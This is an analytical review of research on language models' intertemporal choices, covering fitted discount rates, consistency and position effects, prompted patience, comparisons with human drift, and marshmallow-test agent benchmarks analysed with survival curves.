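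The best evidence on the models themselves comes from Fish and colleagues, who asked successive generations the same questions. The discount rate for Anthropic's models fell from 11.4 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 5.3 percent for Claude 4.5 Opus, and for OpenAI's from 6.7 percent for GPT-4o to 4.9 percent for GPT-5. Google's fell from 7.4 percent for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 5.4 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but then rose to 11.3 percent for Gemini 3 Pro Preview, even though that model had a perfect competency score. Better arithmetic therefore can't fully explain the changes, and none of these studies identifies what in a model's training sets the rate it uses when nobody specifies one.

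## Whether the answers reflect a stable preference

A discount rate describes a model only if the model would give much the same answers to slightly different versions of the questions. For a chooser with a stable time preference, delaying a payment further, with nothing else changed, never makes it more attractive, and increasing it never makes it less attractive. If such a chooser prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C. Its choices don't depend on details irrelevant to the payments, such as the order of the options, whether they are labeled a and b or x and y, or which of two equivalent wordings the question uses.

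These conditions allow any degree of patience. Even a person who would give up $1,000 next week for $10 today can meet all of them. If a model doesn't meet them, a discount rate fitted to its answers won't predict how it answers when the questions change.

### Longer waits for less money

In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested how models weigh money against delay. They used Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1 and two versions of Olmo3-7B. Some of these models can write out their reasoning before answering.

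One set of questions offered a choice between a smaller payment today and a payment of $25, $55 or $85 after 7 to 180 days. The other set combined seven pairs of amounts, from $6 against $7 to $40 against $57, with six pairs of dates. In three of the date pairs, even the sooner payment was two or four weeks away. The prompt included an instruction to weigh the payoff of waiting against the length of the wait.

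Tak and colleagues then fitted a surface to the answers:

P(later) = σ(b₀ + b_d × *d* + b_r × *r*)

Here *d* is the extra delay and *r* is the premium, the extra money as a share of the sooner payment. The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. For a chooser with an ordinary time preference, b_r is positive, because more money makes waiting more likely, and b_d is negative, because more delay makes it less likely. The chooser is equally willing to take either option where the sum in brackets is zero, which gives

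*r* = −(b₀ + b_d × *d*) / b_r

This is a straight line that should slope upwards, since a longer wait needs a larger premium. It fits a hyperbolic chooser well, because such a chooser needs a premium of exactly *kd* when the sooner payment is immediate.

With thinking on, Qwen3-4B required less extra money to accept longer waits. Most of the other models, including several with thinking on, also failed to show the expected pattern. The clearest exception was Qwen3-8B, which required larger premiums for longer delays whether thinking was on or off. Even this model discounted short delays only weakly, and turning thinking on changed the premiums it required.

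A straight-line fit is a crude summary, and a model that nearly ignored the delay could show a slight downward slope by accident. Whether or not the slope is accidental, *k* would be zero or negative, so there is no discount rate to report. A larger model can also break the condition on amounts. *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition* notes that Qwen3-32B's choices can be "locally non-monotone", meaning that a larger delayed payment sometimes makes the model less likely to wait.

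Poor arithmetic doesn't explain the result for Qwen3-4B. When Tak and colleagues offered the same model a choice between a sure sum and a gamble, it switched sharply where the gamble's average payoff exceeded the sure sum. A question about a gamble includes everything needed to calculate the average payoff, but a question about delay leaves out the interest rate. In one printed example, Qwen3-8B was offered $100 today or $105 tomorrow. It worked out that $100 might earn about 5 cents overnight, noted several times that the question gave no interest rate, and answered "Indifferent".

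To test consistency in general, Tak and colleagues asked pairs of questions with the options swapped, looked for circular preferences among sets of three options, and checked two further conditions on choices between gambles. Models consistently scored higher with thinking on. Thinking can therefore make a model's choices more consistent without correcting how it treats delay.

The study also looked at emotion, because sadness makes people less willing to wait for money. The researchers induced sadness either by telling the model to pretend to feel it or by steering, which adds a direction to the model's internal activity. Neither method reliably produced the basic pattern of waiting more often when the premium per day of delay is higher, so it is hard to say whether sadness made a model more impatient. The gambling questions gave clearer results. A prompt to act afraid made Qwen3-4B refuse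 nearly every gamble, while steering towards fear reduced its gambling more gradually.

### Choosing with a deadline

Rios-Sialer and colleagues devised a test in which some of the questions have a correct answer. The model chooses between $20,000 in six months and either $100,000, $300,000 or $500,000 in ten years. Most of the prompts state a time horizon, and one example prompt in the paper includes the instruction to select the option with the "greatest benefit for this time horizon". If the horizon is one, two or five years, the six-month option is correct because only it pays out in time.

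The test uses every combination of ten horizons (nine lengths of time and no horizon), the three larger sums, two label styles, two orders of the options and eight descriptions of the situation. That makes 960 prompts, which the researchers gave to 30 models. The table shows how often four of them chose the ten-year option when it could not pay out in time. The last column shows how often each model gave the same answer after the two options swapped places.

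| Model | 1 year | 2 years | 5 years | Same answer in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, thinking off | 55% | 82% | 92% | 23 to 83% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 47% | 50% | 53% | 0 to 6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 1% | 3% | 94 to 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 is a later version of Qwen3-4B that never generates reasoning before answering. Its figures are around 50 percent because it nearly always chose whichever option came first, and half the prompts listed the ten-year option first. Random guessing would also average around 50 percent, but it would give the same answer in both orders about half the time, which this model almost never did. The size of the reward and the style of label made almost no difference.

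The original Qwen3-4B made a different mistake. It chose the ten-year option more often as the horizon grew from one year to five, as if a longer horizon called for a longer investment. One could defend some of these choices, since a promise of $500,000 in ten years might sell for far more than $20,000 after five years. That defence doesn't apply to the Instruct version, because its answers depended on the order of the list.

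Several leading models, including the Claude models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and OpenAI's o3, chose the six-month option in 95 to 100 percent of these cases. Rios-Sialer and colleagues argue that the Claude models used a shortcut, because they chose the six-month option at every horizon below ten years and switched almost completely to the long option at ten. But a model that correctly worked out which payment would arrive in time would switch at the same point. The long option always paid after exactly ten years, so the test can't distinguish the shortcut from correct reasoning, but varying that date would.

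A high score shows that a model can relate a payment date to a deadline. It does not measure patience, because even a very patient chooser should reject money that arrives too late, just as a very impatient one should. Patience affects the choice only when neither payment is too late, as in the prompts that state no horizon. The next table shows how often models chose the ten-year option in those prompts.

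| Model | Six-month option listed first | Ten-year option listed first |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 96% | 92% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 83% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 92% | 100% |

Without a deadline, Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 mostly chose whichever option came second, although they had handled the deadlines well. Haiku showed no mild preference for the long-term option in either order, even though its average across the two orders (62 percent) would suggest one. The Instruct version of Qwen3-4B followed list order when there was a deadline, but without one it chose the long-term option almost regardless of order.

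The position effect also shows that a discount rate measured in one test may be a poor guide to a model's choices in another. Turning $20,000 into $100,000 over the nine and a half years between the payments requires growth of about 18 percent a year, and reaching $500,000 requires about 40 percent. Fish and colleagues found an implied rate of 5.5 percent a year for Haiku 4.5. At that rate, the model should always take the ten-year option, yet it usually refused when that option came first. The two tests differ in other ways, since the longest delay in Fish and colleagues' test was five years and their prompt asked the model to choose for a user, but the 5.5 percent rate still doesn't predict the model's answers to this question.

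GPT-5.4 behaved more as if it had a preference. With no stated time horizon, the model chose the ten-year option in 62.5 percent of prompts when the reward was $100,000 and in all of them when the reward was $300,000 or $500,000. Changing the description of the situation, for instance from an individual's decision to a committee's, also shifted some models' choices by more than 20 percentage points but barely affected others.

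### Telling a model to be patient

An assistant's answers should sometimes change with the prompt, for example when a user says that they care most about the long term. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) measured whether models respond to such an instruction. They gave 12 models a list of eight choices between 20 cents in four weeks and a payment in one week that fell from 20 cents in the first question to 13 cents in the last. Each model had to give the number of the first question where it would switch to the later payment.

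From that number, the researchers calculated a discount factor, the present value of the later payment as a share of its amount. They define the manipulability of time orientation as the difference between the average factor when the prompt told the model to be "future-oriented" and the average when it told the model to be "present-oriented". The factor could range from 0.62 to 0.95, so the largest possible difference was 0.33.

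Only DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3-mini came close to that maximum. Both reason before they answer, and DeepSeek-chat and Grok-3, from the same developers, did much worse, which suggests that reasoning mattered more than the developer. The two successful models also gave more patient answers when told to act as a finance minister and less patient ones when told to imagine a national disaster. Grok-3 and Google's Gemma gave the same answer in every trial.

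Some models, including GPT-4o, discounted future rewards more steeply when told to be future-oriented. Mazyaki and colleagues interpret this as a misunderstanding of the instruction. However, they also report that GPT-4o's answers to the same question varied widely, much like those of the smaller Llama model. If a model answers almost at random, the difference between two averages will sometimes have the wrong sign by chance.

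The price list limits what the measure can show. Waiting three extra weeks for 20 cents instead of 19 pays about 5 percent, or roughly 140 percent a year, so a chooser who wants 5 percent a year and one who wants 100 percent a year would both switch at the second question. A model that is already patient has no room on the list to become more patient, so it can score well only by becoming impatient when asked. Because the model names a single switching point, the format also hides any tendency to switch back and forth.

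No model changed its answers much when told it was a person living in Iran, the United States or Europe. Mazyaki and colleagues count this as a failure to personalise, but patience varies greatly within a country, so an assistant that inferred a user's patience from their country could easily be wrong. The abstract describes a benchmark against human decision-makers, but the paper reports no figures for people and leaves comparison with real human behaviour to future work. The study therefore shows which models follow an instruction about time, but not whether they do so as people would.

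### Noise, misunderstanding or context

Unstable answers can have at least three causes, and each has different consequences for a researcher who wants a discount rate.

One possible explanation for inconsistent answers is noise. A model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. The scattered answers of the small Llama model in Mazyaki and colleagues' study are consistent with noise, and the reliability scores that Fish and colleagues calculated partly measure it. Averaging over more repetitions can remove it. But noise can't explain the downward slope of Qwen3-4B, because Tak and colleagues removed the randomness by making each model choose its most likely word every time. It also can't explain why the Instruct version of Qwen3-4B reversed its choice nearly every time the options swapped places.

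Another cause is a failure to understand the question or work out what follows from it. This is the best explanation for the original Qwen3-4B's choices under a deadline, and probably for its downward slope. Repeating the question makes things worse in these cases, because it gives a precise estimate of something that isn't a preference. The Instruct version's tendency to choose the first option also looks like a failure of understanding. It appeared at horizons of one, two and five years, when the model had to compare the horizon with both payment dates, but not at six months or ten years, which each matched one of the dates.

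The position effect in Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 needs a different explanation, because these models could compare dates with a deadline. Their choices followed list order when the prompt gave no horizon, and also at horizons of 20 and 50 years, when both payments would arrive in time. They seem to apply a criterion well when it rules out one option, but to have only a weak preference of their own when it doesn't.

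The remaining possibility is that a model has a preference that the context determines. DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3-mini fit this account, since they were patient in one role and impatient in another, in directions that make sense. Such a model has a different discount rate for each context, and a researcher can measure each rate as long as the answers within that context are consistent and stay the same when the order changes. Reporting a single rate would be misleading because it would mainly reflect the prompt.

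In tests by Rios-Sialer and colleagues, Qwen3-4B's discount rate varied between questions, which is evidence of instability. With its ordinary persona and no reasoning, the model had a *k* of 0.657 per day on one question, more than 35 times its median. At that rate, $100 in 30 days is worth about $5 now. Rios-Sialer and colleagues also argue that reversals over a single dollar suggest the lack of a coherent preference. When the model reasoned as a heroin patient, for example, it preferred $47 today to $924 in 160 days, but switched to the later payment at $925. This is weaker evidence, because every chooser with a precise indifference point switches over a single dollar, and their search was designed to find that dollar.

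### People also change their answers

A defender of these tests can reply that human discount rates aren't fixed either. People typically want more money to delay a payment than they would give up to receive the same payment sooner, so equivalent wordings can produce different rates. Their answers also change from one session to the next.

In *Remote Experiments in Trust and Time*, Wiegand (2026) reports an unusually detailed study of those changes, conducted with two co-authors. It began with 153 people from introductory economics courses, who answered seven surveys over 12 weeks. They chose between tickets for an earlier and a later draw, each with a real $300 prize.

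The design separates three things that a single questionnaire mixes together. Suppose that a participant makes three choices, and that a higher score means a more patient answer:

- *a* is today's choice between a draw now and a draw in eight weeks.
- *b* is today's choice between a draw in two weeks and a draw in ten weeks.
- *c* is the choice, made two weeks later, between a draw on that day and a draw eight weeks after it.

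Choices *b* and *c* concern draws on the same two dates, so *b* − *c* shows whether the person changed their mind. This difference splits into two parts:

*b* − *c* = (*b* − *a*) + (*a* − *c*)

Questionnaires usually measure present bias as *b* − *a*. The difference *a* − *c* is drift, the change in the person's answer to the same question after two weeks. Someone with no present bias who becomes less patient over those two weeks will abandon their plan and look present-biased.

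Drift accounted for 72 percent of the inconsistency in the sample, and a model in which discounting changes over time best fitted 63 percent of participants. On average, people became less patient during the study. Wiegand suspects a temporary change in this group or an effect of repeated questioning, and doesn't claim a general trend. Wiegand also cites a 2015 experiment by the economist Yoram Halevy, in which between 32 and 56 percent of people gave patterns of answers that neither steady discounting nor ordinary present bias can explain.

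The reply is therefore partly right. A human discount rate measured in one session describes the person only at that time, so it would be unfair to require a model to have one permanent rate. Models are also close to people on one common measure of consistency. On the Kirby questionnaire, the best-fitting *k* accounted for 96 percent of the answers from human controls and 85 to 93 percent of the answers from the models that Rios-Sialer and colleagues tested, a difference of one to three answers out of 27.

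But drift is a different problem from the failures in the deadline test. A person who wants a larger premium in March than in January can still want more money for a longer wait in both months, and so have a meaningful discount rate in each. A model that picks whichever option comes first has no such rate. It is less clear how far people share this weakness. Neither study gives a human error rate for comparison, because Rios-Sialer and colleagues gave the deadline test only to models, and Wiegand's survey used an interface that prevented participants from switching back and forth.

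Repeating a test after several weeks is also much less informative for a model than for a person. A model doesn't change over that time unless its developer changes it, so repeating an identical prompt measures only the randomness in its choice of words. With that randomness turned off, a model that always picks the first option would have perfect retest stability. A more useful retest swaps the order of the options, changes their labels and rewords the question.

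## The marshmallow test run step by step on language-model agents

The questionnaires about money measure only delay choice, whereas the marshmallow test also measures delay maintenance. An early attempt to give the test to a language model did not measure delay maintenance.

### One answer for the whole wait

Coletta, Dwarakanath and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-driven Imitation of Subrational Behavior*, wanted a cheap way to imitate human behaviour in economic simulations. They told GPT-4 that it was Janice, a child of a given age who could have one candy now or two after a wait, and had it finish the sentence "Janice decides to". They cut off each answer after five tokens (words or pieces of words), which left no room for reasoning, and collected ten answers for each age and delay. The table shows how often Janice waited.

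| Janice's age | 15 minutes | 2 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 0% |
| 3 | 80% | 20% |
| 4 | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% |

Coletta and colleagues note that this fits research in which the ability to wait improves markedly at about age three to four. But the children in Mischel and Ebbesen's experiment, mostly four or five years old, lasted only about a minute on average with both treats in view. Coletta and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's willingness to wait 15 minutes may reflect how children's preferences have changed in 50 years. A simpler explanation is that GPT-4 only had to say it would wait, which is much easier than waiting. Coletta and colleagues also doubt that a real two-year-old could tell 15 minutes from two hours.

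The researchers changed the story to check whether GPT-4 was repeating famous results from memory. In GPT-4's answers, a five-year-old Janice agreed to wait two months for a second candy but not two years. She also refused to wait two hours when the candy was replaced with two bitter melons. A Janice who disliked bitter tastes waited two hours for a second bitter melon, hoping to trade both for something sweet. Only one answer was printed for each version, so the results show that GPT-4 could respond to a new story but not how reliably it weighed the delay.

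### Twenty chances to eat

Manakina, Bogdanov and Lung (2026), three researchers at Carleton University in Ottawa, built a version of the marshmallow test with an actual sequence of decisions. *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* reports their test of one small Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and was presented at a workshop of the NeurIPS conference in 2025. The same team then extended the test to eight models in the study by Bogdanov and colleagues.

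The prompt tells the agent that it has one marshmallow and will receive two if it lasts 20 minutes without eating. It may eat the marshmallow at any time, which ends the wait. Every step begins with a message such as "Minute 1 of 20 has passed" and a history of the run so far. The agent writes down a thought and can use a tool called "raise a question" to ask itself up to three questions. It must then answer either "I wait" or "I eat the marshmallow". Eating scores 1 point and ends the run, while lasting to the end scores 2. The researchers record these points, but they have no effect on the model.

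The researchers varied four parts of the set-up:

| What varied | Settings |
|---|---|
| Age of the persona | child, adult, senior, none |
| The persona's desire for sweets | craves them, likes them, neutral, none |
| Other agents | hidden, or visible along with their recent choices |
| Self-questioning | required at each step, or optional |

This gives 4 × 4 × 2 × 2 = 64 combinations. The first study had 3,200 trials with six agents each, or 19,200 runs in total, about 300 per combination.

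Unlike Mischel's children, the agent knows from the start how long the wait will last.

### Survival curves and hazards

A success rate alone can't show whether agents all give in at once or one by one. The Carleton team therefore used survival analysis, which medical researchers developed to study how long patients live, and counted an agent as surviving for as long as it kept waiting.

The survival curve *S*(*t*) is the share of agents still waiting after step *t*. The hazard *h*(*t*) is the chance of giving in at step *t*, given that the agent has waited until then. They are linked by

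*S*(*t*) = *S*(*t* − 1) × (1 − *h*(*t*))

Suppose that 125 of 1,000 agents eat at the first step. The hazard is 12.5 percent, and the curve falls to 87.5 percent. If 7 of the remaining 875 eat at the next step, the hazard is 0.8 percent, because it is calculated only from agents that have not yet eaten. The Kaplan-Meier method, which both studies use, estimates the curve by multiplying together the share of remaining agents that hold out at each step. The area under the curve up to the last step gives the average number of steps waited, counting agents that never ate as having waited until the last step.

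To separate the effects of the four factors, the team fitted a regression to every decision of every agent:

ln(*h* / (1 − *h*)) = α_t + *X*β

The odds of eating are *h* / (1 − *h*). Each step has its own baseline α_t, *X* records which conditions apply to the agent, and β measures their effects. The odds ratio, e^β, is the factor by which a condition multiplies the odds of eating at any step, so a ratio of 1 means no effect.

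Odds ratios can make effects look larger than they are. If an adult persona has a 1 percent chance of eating at some step, an odds ratio of 8.65 raises it to about 8 percent, and one of 66 raises it to about 40 percent. The model also uses the same odds ratio for a condition at every step, which may well be wrong for a persona that craves sweets.

### What the agents did

In the first study, 75.9 percent of the agents waited to the end. Another 12.5 percent ate at the first step, which was about half of those that gave in. The pattern was milder in the second study, where 82.4 percent waited to the end and 6.2 percent ate at the first step. The next table compares the odds ratios from the two studies.

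| Comparison | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Child rather than adult | 66.3 | 8.65 |
| Senior rather than adult | 7.55 | 5.60 |
| Likes sweets rather than craves them | 0.28 | 0.45 |
| Neutral about sweets rather than craves them | 0.03 | 0.26 |
| No stated desire rather than craving | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| Peers hidden rather than visible | 0.78 | 0.99 |
| Self-questioning required rather than optional | 1.42 | 1.10 |

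The personas affected the results far more than anything else. When Manakina and colleagues removed both age and the desire for sweets from the personas, nearly every agent waited to the end. Prompting an agent to answer as a child who craves sweets is close to telling it to find waiting hard, so an agent that eats the marshmallow in that role is arguably following instructions. The overall figure of 75.9 percent is therefore hard to interpret, because it depends on how many such personas the researchers included. Without them, the figure would have been higher for the same model.

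The researchers had expected that making agents pause to question themselves would help them wait. In the first study, however, 74.1 percent of agents waited to the end when questions were required, compared with 77.6 percent when they were optional. Manakina and colleagues suggest that the questions draw attention to the marshmallow, as thinking about the treats did in Mischel's experiments. The instruction itself may also lead the model to change its answer, since it requires the agent to use the tool to "validate" the same decision 20 times. The design can't separate these explanations. It also doesn't compare reasoning with no reasoning, because the agents wrote down their thoughts in both conditions.

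In the first study, agents appeared more likely to give in when they could see their peers, with an odds ratio of 0.78 for agents that could not see the others. The difference in outcomes was small, with 76.3 percent of the isolated agents lasting to the end, compared with 75.4 percent of those with visible peers. The effect disappeared in the second study, where the odds ratio was 0.99, well within chance, and agents with visible peers were slightly more likely to last to the end.

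### How independent the second study is

The two studies probably share data, which would mean the second is not simply a larger replication of the first. In the first, 19,185 runs were valid and 14,566 agents waited to the end, which leaves 4,619 that ate. The second study lists 4,545 explained failures for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, after leaving out 245 failures across all models that fitted no category. If 74 of those 245 came from Gemini, the counts match exactly. Both studies also report 15 invalid runs, although the second has more than four times as many runs. Most likely, the second study includes the first one's Gemini runs and had no invalid runs from the other seven models.

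If so, no one has independently replicated Gemini's results, and the new evidence comes from the other seven models. The missing peer effect is also more striking, because the pooled odds ratio of 0.99 would include Gemini's runs, with their ratio of 0.78. The other models must then, on balance, have shown a slight effect in the opposite direction. The peer effect therefore looks peculiar to Gemini rather than a general tendency of agents to copy each other.

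| Model | Released | Explained failures |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 2025 | 4,545 |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 2025 | 3,350 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2024 | 2,123 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 2025 | 1,363 |
| Devstral Small | 2025 | 1,183 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2025 | 934 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 2024 | 267 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2024 | 15 |

These counts can't be converted into failure rates because Bogdanov and colleagues don't give the number of runs for each model, which evidently varied. They report that 17.6 percent of agents ate, but 14,025 out of 84,540 is 16.6 percent. The higher figure is an equally weighted average over the 512 combinations of model and condition, and the two would match if every combination had the same number of runs.

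Most of the eight models are small, and all of them are old by the standards of late 2026. The two large ones, DeepSeek 3.1 and Qwen3-235B, came out in 2025. The current leading models may not give in as often, or for the same reasons, particularly since even these older models almost always waited when they had no persona.

### A median for agents that never eat

Both studies report a median time to eating, about 14.8 steps in the first and 17 in the second. The median is the step by which half of the agents have eaten. When more than three quarters of them never eat, the survival curve never falls to half, so there is no median.

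Bogdanov and colleagues describe their 17 steps as the median among the agents that failed. That can't be right either, because their unrounded figure is 16.9785, and the median of a set of whole numbers is always a whole number or halfway between two. An appendix gives nearly identical values for the two peer conditions, 16.97 and 16.99, and labels them as means across cells, or combinations of conditions. The team therefore seems to have taken a median within each cell, counting agents that never ate as lasting to the limit, and then averaged the medians. A cell in which most agents waited would contribute the maximum, even if the few that gave in had all done so immediately.

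Their average waiting time of 16.47 steps gives a better estimate of how long the agents that ate had waited. The 82.45 percent that never ate waited the full 19 steps, contributing 0.8245 × 19 = 15.67 steps to this average. The other 17.55 percent contributed the remaining 0.80, so they waited an average of 0.80 / 0.1755, or about 4.6 steps, before eating. The same calculation gives about 1.6 steps for the first study. Agents that failed typically failed early, although the reported medians suggest otherwise.

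### The reasons agents gave

Before eating, each agent wrote a last thought, and Bogdanov and colleagues sorted 14,025 of these into seven categories. They drew up the categories by reading 100 thoughts, then had a newer model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, label the rest. Two of them checked 200 labels, and their agreement with the model had a kappa of 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

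| Reason | All failures | Steps 0 to 5 | Steps 14 to 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impulse or craving | 37.4% | 42.6% | 16.0% |
| Weighing costs and benefits | 34.4% | not given | 42.4% |
| Rules and self-control | 12.8% | not given | not given |
| Fatigue | 10.6% | not given | 19.7% |
| What other agents did | 2.5% | not given | not given |
| Confusion about the rules | 1.6% | not given | not given |
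| A special opportunity | 0.8% | not given | not given |

The wording changed in the same direction. Words such as "want" and "crave" fell from about 5 per 100 words in early failures to 2.5 in late ones, while words about duration, such as "already" and "waited", rose from 1.6 to 4. This resembles a person who is tempted at first and grows weary later. Bogdanov and colleagues think the models have most likely learned how people write about self-control, and they don't conclude that the models tire. They add that the task itself makes some reasons more natural than others, because an agent at the first step has no long wait to complain about.

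The differences between the table's early and late columns also may not show a change over time, because each agent gives only one reason, when it eats, so the columns describe different agents. Child personas cited impulse in 53.8 percent of their failures and costs and benefits in 11.6 percent. For seniors, the figures were 18.7 and 63.8 percent. If impulsive child personas eat first, impulse will dominate the early failures and fade from the later ones even if no agent's reasons would have changed. The most common reason also varied by model. It was impulse for Gemini, Llama and GPT-OSS-20B, and costs and benefits for Claude 3 Haiku, Qwen3-235B and GPT-4o mini. A fair test would compare early and late failures within the same model and persona.

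Bogdanov and colleagues call these profiles "failure fingerprints" and group the models by when they fail. Some of the groupings are uncertain, because GPT-4o mini's fingerprint is based on 15 failures, and they list Qwen3-235B among the models with a nearly flat hazard in one part of the paper and among those that fail early in another.

The reasons agents gave for eating also varied with the social setting. Agents that could see their peers cited them in 5 percent of failures and fatigue in 7.7 percent, while isolated agents never cited peers and cited fatigue in 13.4 percent. The setting hardly changed how often agents ate, which is a reason not to treat their explanations as the causes of eating.

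The paper's most striking claim is that thoughts with more reasoning are more often contradictory. The researchers measured reasoning by counting connecting words such as "because", "if" and "however" per 100 words, and split the thoughts into four groups by that count. They classed a thought as contradictory if it contained statements in favour of both waiting and eating. From the group with the fewest connecting words to the group with the most, the share of contradictory thoughts was 0.43, 1.54, 1.15 and 1.89 percent.

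The correlation between the density of connecting words and contradiction is 0.04, which is close to zero and statistically significant only because there are nearly 14,000 thoughts. At least 98 percent of the thoughts in every group contained no contradiction as the researchers defined it. Even this small correlation may come from how they defined the two quantities. "I should wait, but I'll eat it now" counts as contradictory, and its "but" also counts as a connecting word, yet the sentence is an ordinary description of giving in and needn't be a failure of logic. The analysis also uses the density of connecting words rather than the length of the reasoning, and covers only agents that ate, so it can't show whether reasoning makes an agent more or less likely to wait.

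### Why discounting can't explain a late failure

An agent that eats the marshmallow could be impatient in the economist's sense. With *n* steps left, an exponential discounter values two marshmallows at the end at 2 × δ^*n*, and one marshmallow now at 1. At the start, with 20 steps to go, it should wait if

2 × δ^20 > 1, so δ > 0.5^(1/20) ≈ 0.966

A chooser that discounts rewards by more than about 3.4 percent per step should therefore eat at once. A hyperbolic discounter should wait if its *k* is below 0.05 per step.

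The next table covers three agents that are each just patient enough to start waiting. It shows the present value of the two marshmallows to each agent as the wait goes on. The marshmallow in hand is always worth 1.

| Steps left | Exponential, δ = 0.97 | Hyperbolic, k = 0.04 | Quasi-hyperbolic, β = 0.7, δ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.09 | 1.11 | 1.15 |
| 10 | 1.47 | 1.43 | 1.27 |
| 1 | 1.94 | 1.92 | 1.39 |

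In every column, waiting becomes more attractive with each step because the delay to the larger reward shrinks while the delay to the smaller one stays the same. So no discount function in which value falls with delay can make an agent start waiting and then switch to the smaller reward.

This is consistent with preference reversals, in which people abandon a patient plan when the smaller reward comes within reach. Here the smaller reward is within reach from the start, so an agent with a strong present bias might plan the day before to wait, then eat at the first step. It has no reason to eat at step 12, and would never plan to, because waiting to eat one marshmallow is worse than eating it immediately.

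Discounting can therefore explain the spike at the first step but none of the later failures. This makes the reasons given in the late failures look odd. An agent that eats at step 15 after weighing costs and benefits has rejected a better bargain than the one it accepted 15 times. An agent that doesn't discount at all can't lose by waiting, since it still gets its one marshmallow if it gives in later.

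### Noise, and agents that differ

The simplest explanation for eating after the first step is that the model samples its words partly at random. Both studies allowed some randomness, and the second used a temperature (the setting that controls it) of 0.5. If an agent that would otherwise always wait has a 1 percent chance of answering wrongly at each step, its chance of getting through 20 steps is 0.99²⁰, or 82 percent, which is almost exactly the second study's overall result.

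Researchers have used the same arithmetic for ordinary work by AI agents. Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) proposes that an agent has a constant risk of failing for each minute a task would take a person. Each agent would then have a half-life, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) similarly calculates that if an agent gets 99 percent of its steps right, its chance of a perfect run falls below half at 69 steps. The paper treats this only as a baseline, partly because a working agent can notice and correct a mistake. The marshmallow task is closer to the baseline in that respect, because eating ends the run.

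However, a constant error rate fits the total but not the timing. It predicts that 1 percent of agents would eat at the first step, but 6.2 percent did. After that step, the second study's results correspond to an average hazard of about 0.7 percent per step.

A hazard that falls like this suggests that agents settle down once they have resisted the first temptation, but it could also arise without any agent changing. In the debate over agents' half-lives, Ord gave up the constant rate in 2026 and concluded that the hazard falls as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) makes the same objection to that conclusion, arguing that data pooled across different tasks can't separate a hazard that falls within each task from differences between the tasks.

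The same applies to personas. Suppose 12 percent of agents are impulsive and have a 50 percent chance of eating at each step, while the other 88 percent have a 0.3 percent chance. Each agent's chance stays the same throughout. At the first step, 6.3 percent of all agents eat. Among those left, 3.5 percent eat at the second step, 1.9 percent at the third, and only about 0.3 percent at the tenth, because almost all the impulsive agents have gone. About 83 percent last to the end. With these invented numbers, the shares of agents that eat at the first step and that last to the end are both close to the second study's results.

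Noise combined with discounting would have a similar effect. A noisy agent makes most of its mistakes when the two options are nearly equal in value, and for an agent that discounts, they are closest at the start of the wait. The noise formula that Goli and Singh used for GPT-4 can be set so that a completely patient agent errs 1 percent of the time. With that setting, an agent with δ = 0.98 has a 13 percent chance of eating with 20 steps left, 4 percent with 10 left and 1 percent with one left.

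A third possibility is that the hazard really falls within a run because the prompt contains the history. An agent that reads its own repeated "I wait" answers may continue the pattern. Researchers could test this by deleting the history at each step, or by plotting the hazard separately for each persona, which the first study's 300 or so runs per combination would allow.

### When the hazard rises again

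None of these accounts predicts that the hazard will rise again. If agents differ but each has a constant hazard, the pooled hazard can only fall, because the agents most likely to eat leave first. Yet Bogdanov and colleagues found a second rise between steps 14 and 19 for two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral Small. Unless this rise is due to chance, at least some agents must have become more likely to eat during the run.

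People can revise their estimate of the remaining wait as time passes, as McGuire and Kable argued in *Rational Temporal Predictions Can Underlie Apparent Failures to Delay Gratification* (2013). Suppose a child thinks it equally likely that the experimenter has left for two minutes on average or for an hour on average. In either case, the chance of a return in the next minute stays the same however long the child has waited. The expected wait is then 31 minutes. If the experimenter hasn't returned after ten minutes, the short absence has become very unlikely, and the expected remaining wait is nearly 60 minutes. A child willing to wait only while the expected remaining wait is at most 45 minutes would sensibly start waiting and then give up after a little over two minutes.

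McGuire and Kable asked people to predict how much longer several kinds of delay would last, and found that the predictions grew with the time already spent waiting. Their working model of the marshmallow test uses such predictions to explain differences between individuals, without assuming that some have less self-control.

The Carleton task almost rules this out, because each message includes how much of the wait is left. The agent would have to lose track of the rules or start to doubt that the second marshmallow will arrive. The doubt would have to be severe, because for an agent that doesn't discount, waiting is the better choice as long as the chance of receiving the promised reward is above one half. Nothing in the task gives the agent a reason for such doubt partway through.

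The other familiar explanation is the cost of waiting. *High monetary reward rates and caloric rewards decrease temporal persistence* reports that people gave up on a delayed payment sooner when money was coming in at a higher average rate, and attributes this to the higher cost of each minute spent waiting. An agent with only two permitted answers has no such cost, because it has nothing else to do with its steps. Even a real cost would not explain late quitting by itself. If each step costs 0.04 of a marshmallow, the whole wait costs 0.8 and is worth starting, and halfway through only 0.4 remains, so there is even less reason to quit. The same is true of a cost that grows from step to step, provided that the agent foresaw it. Late quitting requires waiting to turn out worse than expected, as it does for a child who gets more bored, or wants the treat more, than they had imagined.

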